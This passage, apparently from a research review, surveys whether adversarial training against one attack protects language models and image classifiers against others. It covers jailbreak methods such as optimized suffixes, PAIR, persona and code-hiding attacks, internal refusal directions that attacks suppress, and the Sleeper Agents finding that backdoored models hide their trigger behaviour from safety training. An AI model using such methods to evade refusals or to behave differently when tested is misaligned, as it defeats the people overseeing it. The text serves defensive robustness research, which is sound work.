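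L2 noise was the best single attack to train on, with an unforeseen score of 50.7. Training on L2 and L∞ noise together took twice the computing power and raised the score only to 50.9. The L2 result slightly overstates the protection against unfamiliar attacks, because one of the six unforeseen attacks, L1 noise, is closely related to L2 noise. But scores also rose against warping, snow and texture patterns, which look nothing like L2 noise, though not against fog.

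One of their comparisons used AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and involves no adversarial training. AugMix raised the unforeseen score of a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary images. Generic changes to training can therefore provide some protection against new attacks without any knowledge of a weakness.

### A broader set, measured by activations

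Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to choose a set S wide enough to hold many attack families at once. They wanted every change to an image that a person would not notice. No formula describes that set, so they approximated it with a network's activations:

d(x, x') = |φ(x) − φ(x')|

The list φ(x) contains the activations from all layers of a network processing image x, rescaled so that large layers don't dominate. Two images are close if the network responds to them in nearly the same way at every layer. S is then the set of altered images within a fixed distance ε of the original.

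To check this against human judgment, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at several strengths, the share of people who noticed a difference correlated closely with the distance computed from the network AlexNet (r = 0.94).

They then trained classifiers on attacks confined to this set and tested them on five other kinds: L∞ noise, L2 noise, JPEG noise, spatial warping and recoloring. On photographs in 100 classes, their best network withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of the images, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. On CIFAR-10, a perceptually trained network also outperformed the best network trained directly on all the test attacks, by 27.8% to 21.4%, and took a quarter of the time to train.

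They attribute this to overlap in which images are vulnerable to each attack. Nearly every image that L2 noise or warping could make the model misclassify was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack, but the images vulnerable to L2 noise and those vulnerable to warping overlapped only partly. Training on L2 noise would therefore miss many of the images vulnerable to warping, while perceptual training would include most of both groups.

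The perceptually trained network resisted a wider range of attacks, but it was less accurate against JPEG noise than a network trained on that noise (53.0% compared with 74.8%). It was also less accurate on unaltered photographs than a normally trained network (72.6% compared with 89.1%). Training used a fast approximation of the perceptual attack, and accuracy fell to 2.4% against the full version. The network therefore resisted related attacks much better than the strongest form of the attack it was trained on.

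S excludes changes that people can see, such as a handwritten label or the pasted baseball that changed a model's classification from grey whale to shark in the activation-atlas study. Perceptual training gives no reason to expect protection against either. The idea of defining disturbances by their effect on the activations does carry over to language models, since two prompts can have the same effect inside a model without sharing a word.

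### People searching for failures in text

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) states the coverage condition directly: training discourages catastrophic failures if the attacks sufficiently cover the inputs that cause them. The team, at Redwood Research, built a system in which one language model continues a story by a sentence and a second model, a classifier with 304 million parameters, is meant to block any sentence in which a character is injured. Paid contractors attacked the classifier by trying to write stories with an injury that it would let through. They could write almost anything, so in practice S was whatever they thought of.

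Training used three rounds of attacks. Contractors first wrote 1,492 adversarial examples and near misses by hand, and GPT-3 then produced about 12,500 paraphrases. In the last round, the contractors rewrote another 4,904 examples with a tool that used gradients to highlight the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower the score. Gradients give crude information about the network's internals, so the study is closer to interpretability-guided training than its title suggests.

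| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Without the tool, the increase was about 2.2-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The gain did not come from extra data, because the team removed ordinary stories to make room for adversarial ones and trained every version of the classifier on the same number of examples. Some protection also carried over between methods of attack, since classifiers trained only on the handwritten examples and paraphrases took longer to break with the tool. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the attacks share some "surface area".

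The attacks used in training and testing were similar, though. Contractors produced both by doing the same task through the same kind of interface, so part of the gain may come from the classifier learning to recognize their style. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves with different tactics, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had. Most of the examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions, so its weaknesses were mainly old ones that training had not fixed. The defense was also weak in absolute terms, since an attacker needed only 26 minutes to defeat it, up from 13.

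The last row of the table shows why average performance is a poor measure of the effect of adversarial training. The classifier made so few mistakes on ordinary stories before the training that 100,000 test examples were too few to detect any improvement or harm.

### From random suffixes to optimized ones

Superhuman Go programs lose to specially trained opponents, which shows that ability alone does not make a system robust. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024), a study led by the research group FAR AI, Howe, Zajac and colleagues tested whether larger language models benefit more from adversarial training. They turned the Pythia models, which were trained on the same data at many sizes, into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. Attacks added ten tokens to the end of a text to make the classifier change a correct answer. Without adversarial training, larger models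 were only slightly harder to fool, and chance differences in the original training mattered about as much as a tenfold increase in size.

Adversarial training began with 2,000 ordinary examples and added 200 attacked ones in each round. In the most relevant experiment, the training suffixes were random tokens, and the test suffixes came from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard search algorithm for optimized suffixes. On the spam task, the attack success rate fell below 25% after four rounds for models with more than 100 million parameters. For the best of the smaller models, it was still near 70% after ten rounds.

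Howe and colleagues take this as a sign that protection may spread more widely as models grow, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. Both attacks choose from the same set, all strings of ten tokens, and differ only in how well they search it. In the min-max formula, S and T are identical, and training used a weak search for the "max". Larger models were better at learning from harmless-looking strings in the set how to handle the dangerous ones. That is useful because thorough searches take a lot of compute, but it provides no evidence about role-play or translation. The task also matters, because a spam filter has a correct answer for every text, while a chat model has to decide whether to help.

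### From suffixes to rewritten requests

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark whose first evaluation compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, made it possible to test across attack families that differ more from each other. It also introduced a training method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which trains a chat model on GCG suffixes and keeps updating them as the model changes. Its loss has the same three terms as *MixAT*'s, for refusals, harmful answers and ordinary usefulness.

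Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, later tested the R2D2 version of Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. The success rate of suffix attacks fell from 75% on ordinary Zephyr to zero, and that of the template attack AutoDAN fell from 60% to zero. But PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers, still succeeded on 60% of the requests, down from 87.5%. (The 60% is from the paper's table and chart; its text gives 40%.) An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance succeeded on 42.5%.

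The R2D2 model had apparently learned, in part, to refuse a style of sentence, which makes the AutoDAN result weaker evidence of transfer from suffixes to templates. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same blunt style as the harmful ones in the training data, and the model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if the user asked politely. Harmful requests rephrased politely, with no other trick, succeeded 12.5% of the time, while two more sophisticated attacks never succeeded.

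The usual measures of helpfulness hid this because several standard tests leave out the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Without those markers, the model mostly stopped refusing. A developer could have measured safety with the template and helpfulness without it, and reported excellent results for both.

### Disturbing the embeddings

R2D2 is also very expensive. A suffix search has to try hundreds of tokens at each step, and one training attack takes about 2,570 passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search by attacking the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts each token. Their attack adds a small disturbance δᵢ to each embedding:

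E(v₁) + δ₁, E(v₂) + δ₂, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Ten gradient steps, which take 20 passes, push the disturbances toward making a harmful answer likely. The result need not correspond to any actual text. The researchers usually set ε to between 5% and 10% of the typical size of an embedding.

They used these attacks in two training methods. CAT resembles R2D2 in its loss and mixes in ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful. CAPO is a variant of preference training that does without those conversations and instead penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior. These are the attack success rates on 40 requests for two of the models, in percent:

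| Model | Optimized suffixes | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 20 | 0 | 7.5 | 64 |

None of the three attacks appeared in the training, so all the improvements come from transfer. Transfer was reliable for suffixes and templates but erratic for PAIR. CAT did nothing against PAIR on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral. CAPO nearly stopped PAIR on Mistral, but that model also refused more than a third of the harmless requests, so the comparison is not fair. The best result was CAPO on Phi-3-mini, which blocked every attack and still answered 90% of the harmless requests. With 40 requests, each accounts for 2.5 percentage points,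 so differences of five or ten points mean little.

As a control, Xhonneux and colleagues ran the preference training on the same data without disturbing the embeddings. The success rate of suffix attacks changed by only 2.5 points, rising for one model and falling for the other, so the disturbances were essential. A control with random disturbances of the same size would have shown whether their direction mattered as well.

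They also report that, across versions of Gemma, another small model, resistance to embedding attacks correlated almost perfectly with resistance to suffixes (r = 0.99). The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four versions. The correlation also doesn't cover PAIR, where the transfer was least dependable.

The coverage condition cannot explain the protection in these results if coverage is measured at the input, because the tested attacks lie far outside S. Replacing one word with another usually moves its embedding by much more than 10%, and a suffix or template adds tokens to the request. A plausible explanation is that coverage has to be measured further inside the model, where it depends more on whether two attack families change the same activations than on whether their text looks alike. If small disturbances to the embeddings and a well-chosen suffix produce similar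 changes in later layers, training on the former also protects against the latter. PAIR may produce different changes, for instance by making the request seem innocent.

### Triggers that the search does not find

The hardest case is a weakness that the attacker knows about but the developer's search never finds. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. They then searched for other prompts that set off the same behavior and trained the models not to misbehave on them. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Training had taught them to distinguish the trigger from its imitations more precisely, so they looked safer in tests while the original weakness remained.

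## Measurements inside models: do different attack families work the same way?

The experiments with disturbed embeddings suggested that protection against one attack extends to others that cause the same changes inside a model, even if their texts have nothing in common. Researchers can check this by running an open model on different attacks and comparing the activations. If translation, role-play and optimized suffixes all weaken the same internal signal, then training a model to withstand that disturbance should stop all three. If each disturbs something different, training against one should do little to stop the others.

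### Averaging and comparing shifts

The usual measurement starts with pairs of prompts. One prompt is a plain harmful request, and the other is the same request with an attack applied. The jailbreak vector of an attack family j is the average difference in activations:

v_j = mean over requests of (activations with the attack − activations without it)

Researchers often take the activations at the last token of the request, in a middle layer. The topic of the request mostly cancels out, which leaves the effect of the attack. To compare two families, they compute the cosine similarity of their vectors:

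cos(v₁, v₂) = (v₁·v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a similarity close to 0. Finally, researchers intervene by subtracting one family's vector while the model processes an attack from another family, and check whether the model now refuses.

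Suppose a toy model has two activations and refuses whenever the first exceeds 2. A harmless request gives (1, 0) and a plain harmful request gives (4, 0). Translating the harmful request moves it to (1, 2) and rewriting it as role-play moves it to (1, −2), so both attacks work. The jailbreak vectors, which are the changes each attack makes to the activations, are (−3, 2) and (−3, −2), with a cosine similarity of 5/13, or about 0.38. Subtracting the translation vector from the role-play attack's activations gives (4, −4), and the model refuses. Subtracting one family's vector counters the other family's attack because both attacks lower the first activation by 3, even though they change the second in opposite directions.

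### Vectors that counter other families

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, applied this method to 26 types of attack and 352 harmful requests. Their main results come from four older chat models that are easy to jailbreak. The vectors of the effective attacks had an average similarity between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model. Two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translation into Italian, were much less similar to them. Translation into Italian did not work as a jailbreak. A harmless wrapper around the request would have been a stricter control, since many of the attacks add instructions and a translation does not.

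Ball and colleagues then subtracted each vector during attacks that had previously succeeded, from its own family and from others. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still worked:

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | MPT-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak vectors (average) | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| The same, without their harmfulness component | 48.0 | 39.7 | 29.6 | 6.6 |
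| Random vector of equal length | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

This is the best evidence for a shared mechanism. Even the vector for optimized suffixes, which are unreadable, stopped attacks written in ordinary language. But a random push also stopped between 29% and 43% of the attacks, so successful jailbreaks are fragile and part of the vectors' effect is simple disruption. The vectors also lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test, by at most 2.8 points on the Vicuna and MPT models but by 16 points on Qwen, where they seemed to work best.

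The experiment in the middle row tested whether the attack families all weaken the model's harmfulness signal. Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites, and found that successful attacks weakened this signal in most of the models. Removing the direction from the jailbreak vectors made them much less effective on three models, so a weaker harmfulness signal is a large part of what the families have in common there. On MPT-7B, removing it made almost no difference.

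However, removing the harmfulness direction barely changed the cosine similarities. On the three models where that direction mattered, it contributed much of the attacks' effect, but most of the similarity between families came from something else, so high similarity alone is weak evidence of a shared cause. The size of the drop in the harmfulness signal didn't predict success either. On Qwen, an attack that gives the model an evil persona lowered the signal relatively little and still worked about 96% of the time.

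Ball and colleagues also tested three better-defended Llama models, on which only two or three of the attacks worked often enough to study. The jailbreak vectors reduced the attacks' success rate to between 0% and 18%, compared with 57% to 85% for random vectors. But there were only 37 to 50 successful prompts per model and few kinds of attack, so these results provide little evidence about how many attack families share a mechanism in a well-defended model.

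### Leaving the region where the model refuses

Earlier studies disagreed about which layers jailbreaks affect and whether the change is gradual or sudden. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, blame this disagreement on small samples, often of about 100 prompts. They collected more than 32,000 prompts, including jailbreaks from seven attack methods, and studied the resulting activations in Vicuna-7B. Harmful prompts that the model refused formed a cluster, and successful jailbreaks mostly lay outside it. This shift began in the early layers and was largest in the early and middle ones.

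To find the edge of the cluster, Gao and colleagues pushed the activations of harmful requests a distance r in a random direction û:

h' = h + r û

With no push, the model refused more than 99% of the time. Refusals declined as r grew, with a steep drop over a narrow range of distances that Gao and colleagues interpret as a "safety boundary". But if a large enough push in a random direction can stop the model from refusing, the seven attacks could each cross the boundary in a different direction. The finding that they all end up outside the same region therefore doesn't show that they get there in the same way.

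Their defense pulls extreme activations back toward the average. It replaces each number x with

x' = α tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the average in that layer, and α and β set how tightly the defense confines the numbers. Gao and colleagues tuned these settings against a single suffix that works on many requests, so their results show how far a defense tuned on suffixes carries over. On Vicuna-7B, with 50 harmful requests, it raised the share of blocked attacks from 4% to 100% for suffixes optimized separately for each request. For AutoDAN, which also optimizes its prompts, the share rose only from 6% to 44%, for PAIR's rewritten requests from 30% to 76%, and for DeepInception, which uses a fixed template, from 10% to 58%. Protection clearly spread beyond suffixes, but it was far from complete.

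The paper's abstract reports that the defense blocked more than 98% of attack attempts on average. That figure is for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which blocked an average of 98% across the same four attacks with the defense but already blocked about 74% without it. On Vicuna-7B, the average with the defense was about 70%.

### A common direction in models that accept images

Adding an image, even a blank one, to a harmful text request can make a vision-language model more likely to answer it. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. For harmful requests with images, they subtracted the model's average activations on refused requests from its average activations on answered ones, which gave a direction. They did this for three kinds of image in each of three datasets, and in one layer of the model LLaVA-1.5-7B,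 every pair of the nine directions had a similarity above 0.7.

For each new prompt, the defense measures how far the image has moved the activations along this direction and removes that movement if it is a large enough part of the total shift. On one dataset, this reduced the attack success rate against LLaVA from 84.9% to 12.4%. Directions computed from the two other datasets gave nearly the same result. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left the rate at 84.2%, so the drop was not simply the result of disturbing the activations. Adding the direction made the model answer 68% to 80% of the harmful requests it had refused, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction.

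The direction therefore affects refusal, but the way Wei and colleagues computed it makes agreement between datasets likely. The activations at the end of a prompt may already reflect whether the model is about to refuse. The difference between answered and refused requests could then capture an outcome that all successful attacks share, however they reach it. All the attacks also use an image, and the defense does not cover text-only jailbreaks.

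Unlike Ball and colleagues, Wei and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm in jailbroken requests but fails to refuse them. The requests remained clearly distinguishable from harmless ones inside the model, and the harmful answers often included warnings.

### Attacks that transfer between models

Jailbreaks developed on one model that also work on another provide a different kind of evidence. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each prompt from 20 open models. They measured a jailbreak's strength as its average score from a judge that rates how harmful and useful the answers are.

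They measured the similarity of two models using only harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, and then compared the resulting links:

similarity = (links found in both models) ÷ (links found in at least one)

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one tended to predict its success on the other. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, though it was also strong between some dissimilar ones. Fine-tuning one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts made the two more similar and made jailbreaks transfer better between them.

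Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a basic flaw in how models represent text, not only gaps in safety training. This is consistent with a shared mechanism but does not establish one, because two similar models could have the same 33 separate flaws. A training defense requires protection to transfer between attack families within one model, but their analysis compares models.

### Probes that fail on unfamiliar families

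If all attack families worked the same way, a probe that predicts when some of them will succeed should also work on the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 35 attack methods, 300 harmful requests and five models. Their probes used the activations at the last token of a prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed. On new prompts from attacks included in the probes' training, accuracy was at least 70%, and above 80% on three of the models.

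Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on the ten most successful attacks, leaving out a different one each time. Accuracy on the omitted attack was often below chance, and few probes exceeded 80%. A score below chance means that patterns associated with success in the training attacks were associated with failure in the omitted one. More flexible, nonlinear probes had the same problem.

Another possible explanation is that the probes do well partly by recognizing the style of the more successful attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median attack succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so style could help predict success. A probe that relied on this would fail on an unfamiliar style even if every attack had the same underlying effect. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect.

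A study from October 2026 also finds differences between attack methods. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built a system that monitors a stream of attacks and raises an alarm when a new method appears. For each known method k, it calculates how unusual a prompt's activations would be:

p_k = (1 + number of reference prompts from k at least as far from k's average) ÷ (1 + number of reference prompts from k)

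The distance accounts for how much the method's prompts normally vary. A low p_k is evidence that the prompt did not come from method k. The system averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm only if every known method fits poorly for three steps in a row.

When each of eleven attack methods was held out in turn, this system detected 46% of the switches to the unfamiliar method. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Both raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of the streams that contained only known methods. How often the system detected a new method correlated almost perfectly with that method's distance from the nearest known one (r = 0.98 across the eleven methods).

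Some methods therefore look new inside the model, while others closely resemble a known one. Qian and colleagues tested detection, not training, so their results don't show whether a trained defense carries over better to methods that resemble a known one, as might be expected. Activations also reflect a prompt's wording, so two attacks can look different but work the same way. In the toy model, a detector could perfectly separate translation from role-play using the second number, although both attacks succeed by lowering the first.

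### More than one way to turn off refusal

Arditi and colleagues found one direction whose removal stops a model from refusing. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether there are others. They used gradients to search for directions, instead of averaging activations. Adding a qualifying direction must make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it must make the model answer harmful ones while leaving its answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

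They found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions in every model they tested:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The vectors bᵢ are orthogonal, and mixtures of them also control refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grows. Orthogonal directions do not necessarily act through separate mechanisms, because later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, another orthogonal to it also became weaker in later layers.

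They therefore used a stricter definition, in which two directions are independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged in every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this condition in each model. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of them at once made the model answer harmful requests more often, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the usual refusal direction.

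An attacker who can only write prompts can reach at least one of these alternatives. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized suffixes to suppress a direction independent of the usual refusal direction, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A defense built around one direction could therefore leave another open to attack. The result doesn't show that common attacks work this way, because the researchers designed the suffixes to do so. Yu and colleagues' experiment of restoring the refusal direction under attack covers only one of these directions.

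### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Much of the disagreement makes sense if recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding by Zhao and colleagues that the difference between harmful and harmless requests gives a harmfulness direction when measured at the last token of the request, and the refusal direction when measured at the markers that follow the request, just before the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are closely aligned in the middle layers but diverge in the late ones.

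Chua and colleagues measured both signals in a late layer during successful jailbreaks of three kinds:

| Attack | Method | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Ball and colleagues could therefore be right that many attacks hide the harm from the model, and Wei and colleagues could be right that others leave it visible but prevent the refusal. The result for PAIR is puzzling because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. Evidently, a strong signal along a direction does not guarantee a refusal.

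Chua and colleagues also trained models on this finding. Their method, HARC, makes both signals strong on harmful requests and weak on harmless ones. For harmful requests, the main term in the loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities of the activations to the two directions and m is the level that each should reach. A similar term applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because the harmfulness signal often returns once the model starts writing harmful text. As a control, Chua and colleagues gave another copy of the model ordinary refusal training on the same data. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, with the share of refused requests from a set of harmless ones that sound risky:

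| Model | PAIR | Persuasion | DeepInception | CodeAttack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 4.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| HARC | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 3.5 |

The measurements correctly indicated HARC's weak point. HARC nearly stopped PAIR, which leaves one of the two signals intact, but helped little against CodeAttack, which suppresses both. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the loss having almost no gradient when the activations are at right angles to both directions. This can't be right as stated, because the gradient of a cosine is largest at right angles. A better explanation is that HARC links the two signals, and the link can't help when an attack sets off neither. HARC did, however, reduce CodeAttack's success rate on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B from 68.8% to 24.2%.

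The control, ordinary refusal training, shows how much of HARC's protection came from the internal finding. On Llama-3.1-8B, the control did about as well as HARC against PAIR and persuasion, so HARC's clearest advantage was refusing far fewer harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, HARC was also much better against persuasion, which succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the control. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to the defense.

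### From similar shifts to trained defenses

Attack families can share part of their effect and still differ in most of it. Ball and colleagues found average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 between the families' vectors, which means that only 24% to 44% of one vector's squared length lies along another. That overlap is enough for one family's vector to counter another, and it leaves plenty of difference for a probe or detector to pick up.

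The choice of models probably matters too. The evidence that text attacks share mechanisms comes mainly from weakly defended models such as Vicuna. Kirch and colleagues' probes also transferred best on Ministral-8B, which they describe as lacking explicit safety fine-tuning. Perhaps many attacks can get past a weak defense in the same way, while only more specialized attacks can get past a stronger one. Testing this guess would require comparing versions of one model that differ only in their safety training.

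Even when two attacks cause largely the same shift, a defense trained on one may not work against the other, because training a model is a different operation from subtracting a vector. In the toy model, subtracting the translation vector stopped the role-play attack, but it would also move a harmless request from (1, 0) to (4, −2), which the model would refuse. In training, the model has to learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Translation lowers a harmful request's first number to 1, the same value as for harmless requests, so a model trained on translations can't use that number and may instead learn to refuse when the second number is high. It would then still answer the role-play attack at (1, −2), and it might refuse harmless translations.

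Now suppose that both attacks lower the first number only to 1.8. Training on translations could teach the model to refuse whenever that number is above 1.5, which would also stop role-play. The jailbreak vectors would be (−2.2, 2) and (−2.2, −2). Their similarity is lower than before (about 0.10 compared with 0.38), yet the defense would work against both attacks. The success of training depends on how much evidence of harm remains after the attack, which the similarity of two average shifts does not measure.

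The measurements also describe a model before it has been trained to resist the attacks. That training can change which directions control refusal, and an attacker can then look for one that it doesn't protect.

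## Latent adversarial training experiments

Latent adversarial training searches the model at every step for the disturbance of its activations that does the most damage, then trains the model to behave well despite it. Because each search uses the current model, the method doesn't rely on outdated measurements. Developers also don't need any examples of attacks such as translation or role-play.

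### The algorithm

Researchers choose a layer and treat the model as two parts. The first part, f, turns the input x into activations at that layer, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an answer. The disturbance δ goes in between:

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

This is the usual min-max formula with δ moved from the input to the activations, so S is now the set of all disturbances no longer than ε. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, solved it by repeating three steps:

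1. Run the model on a batch of examples and record the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Calculate how small changes in the activations would affect the loss, and move δ a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. Repeat this several times.
3. Keep δ in place and adjust the model's weights to lower the loss.

They also kept each disturbed activation within the range of values found in the batch, to keep the search out of regions the network never uses. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used the method as a comparison, with ε = 6, 16 search steps, disturbances at the embeddings and three deeper layers, and 500 training steps.

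This form is untargeted, because the search only tries to prevent the right answer and any wrong answer will do. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted form for language models, which pairs each harmful request with both a refusal and a specific harmful answer. The search minimizes one loss and the training minimizes its mirror image:

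attack loss = −log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal))

defense loss = −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful answer))

The first two losses use the model's probabilities with the disturbance in place. Training adds a third loss on ordinary conversations, without any disturbance, to keep the model helpful. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from disturbing several layers at once, and settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit ε on the disturbance.

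### One training step with small numbers

Take a toy model with two activations, h₁ and h₂, and three possible responses to a request. Each response has a score:

refuse = 3h₁, comply = 4h₂, nonsense = 1 − 4h₂

The probability of a response is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all three. A harmful request gives h = (1, 0), so the scores are 3, 0 and 1. The disturbance can have a length of at most 1. To one decimal place, the untargeted search finds δ = (−0.6, −0.8) and the targeted search finds δ = (−0.6, 0.8):

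| Disturbance | Refuse | Comply | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 4% | 11% |
| Untargeted | 5% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Targeted | 12% | 88% | 0.4% |

The untargeted disturbance is better at preventing refusal, but it does so by making the model babble, which is no use to an attacker.

Training then adjusts the weights with one gradient step of size 1 on the loss −log P(refuse), leaving the constant in the nonsense score fixed. If the step uses the targeted disturbance, the refusal score becomes about 3.35h₁ + 0.70h₂ and the compliance score about −0.35h₁ + 3.30h₂. The chance of refusal under that disturbance rises from 12% to 35%. If the step uses the untargeted disturbance instead, the chance of refusal under the targeted one falls from 12% to 8%, because the step makes refusal more likely relative to nonsense when h₂ is low but makes refusal less likely when h₂ is high.

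The targeted step also raises the chance of refusing a harmless request at (0, 1) from 2% to 7%, which is why the third loss is necessary. I chose numbers that make untargeted training look bad, and it works better on real models than in this example.

### Untargeted training on images and text

Casper and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning a model: ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training, and training with random disturbances of the activations. The random disturbances were as large as the adversarial ones, so the comparison tests whether searching for adversarial disturbances does more than adding noise.

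Before applying these methods, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned each model on poisoned data to plant hidden triggers. They then fine-tuned it on clean data, which contained no examples of the triggers, and tested it on ordinary inputs, unfamiliar attacks and the triggers. They ran each method with several values of ε and tested the models at several points in training, which gave a range of tradeoffs between ordinary performance and robustness.

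The clearest results came from ResNet-50, an image classifier. The 18 kinds of unfamiliar attack came from an enlarged version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark. At every level of ordinary accuracy, latent adversarial training produced the most robust network. Its improvement over the starting network, measured by the area under the curve of best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness, was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training, both for the unfamiliar attacks and for triggers that were small pasted patches. For triggers that were natural objects in the photograph, the advantage was only 1.5%.

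The advantage was much smaller on text. One experiment trained a classifier to recognize sentences in which someone is injured, the task from Ziegler and colleagues' study, and tested it on attacks that people had written for that study. On these attacks, latent adversarial training improved the same measure by only 1.1% more than disturbing the embeddings did. For hidden triggers, the difference was 1.0%.

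In a second text experiment, Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, with eight trigger words that each produced a nonsensical sentence. They then tried to make the model forget the undesirable text and the triggers by training it only on desirable text. On the BeaverTails dataset, latent training was better than embedding training at making the model forget undesirable text but worse at removing the triggers. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, it was better at removing the triggers. The triggers were identical in both cases, so which method worked better depended on the rest of the training data. A developer who doesn't know the hidden trigger couldn't tell which method would remove it better.

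### When training makes a model more vulnerable

In the image experiment, ordinary adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks at most of the points where Casper and colleagues tested it. Some runs improved, so this doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, but a developer who stopped at an arbitrary point would more likely have weakened the network against these attacks than strengthened it.

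In Llama-2-7B-Chat, all three methods sometimes strengthened the hidden triggers. This happened even with random disturbances, so the effect does not require an adversarial search. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments had already shown that training on imitations of a trigger can leave the real one intact, but here the training data contained no imitations.

The choice of layer also matters. When Casper and colleagues tried different layers of the injury classifier, most early layers worked fairly well and the third of 24 worked best. They disturbed the fourth of 32 layers in Llama 2, but the last stage before the final averaging in ResNet-50. They chose layers partly by measuring robustness, and for the injury classifier they compared layers using the same kind of human-written attacks as in the main test, so those attacks were not fully held out. This also weakens the claim that the method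 needs no knowledge of attacks, since a developer with no attacks to test against could not have chosen the layer this way.

None of these experiments tested jailbreaks, which Casper and colleagues left to later work.

### Targeted training against jailbreaks

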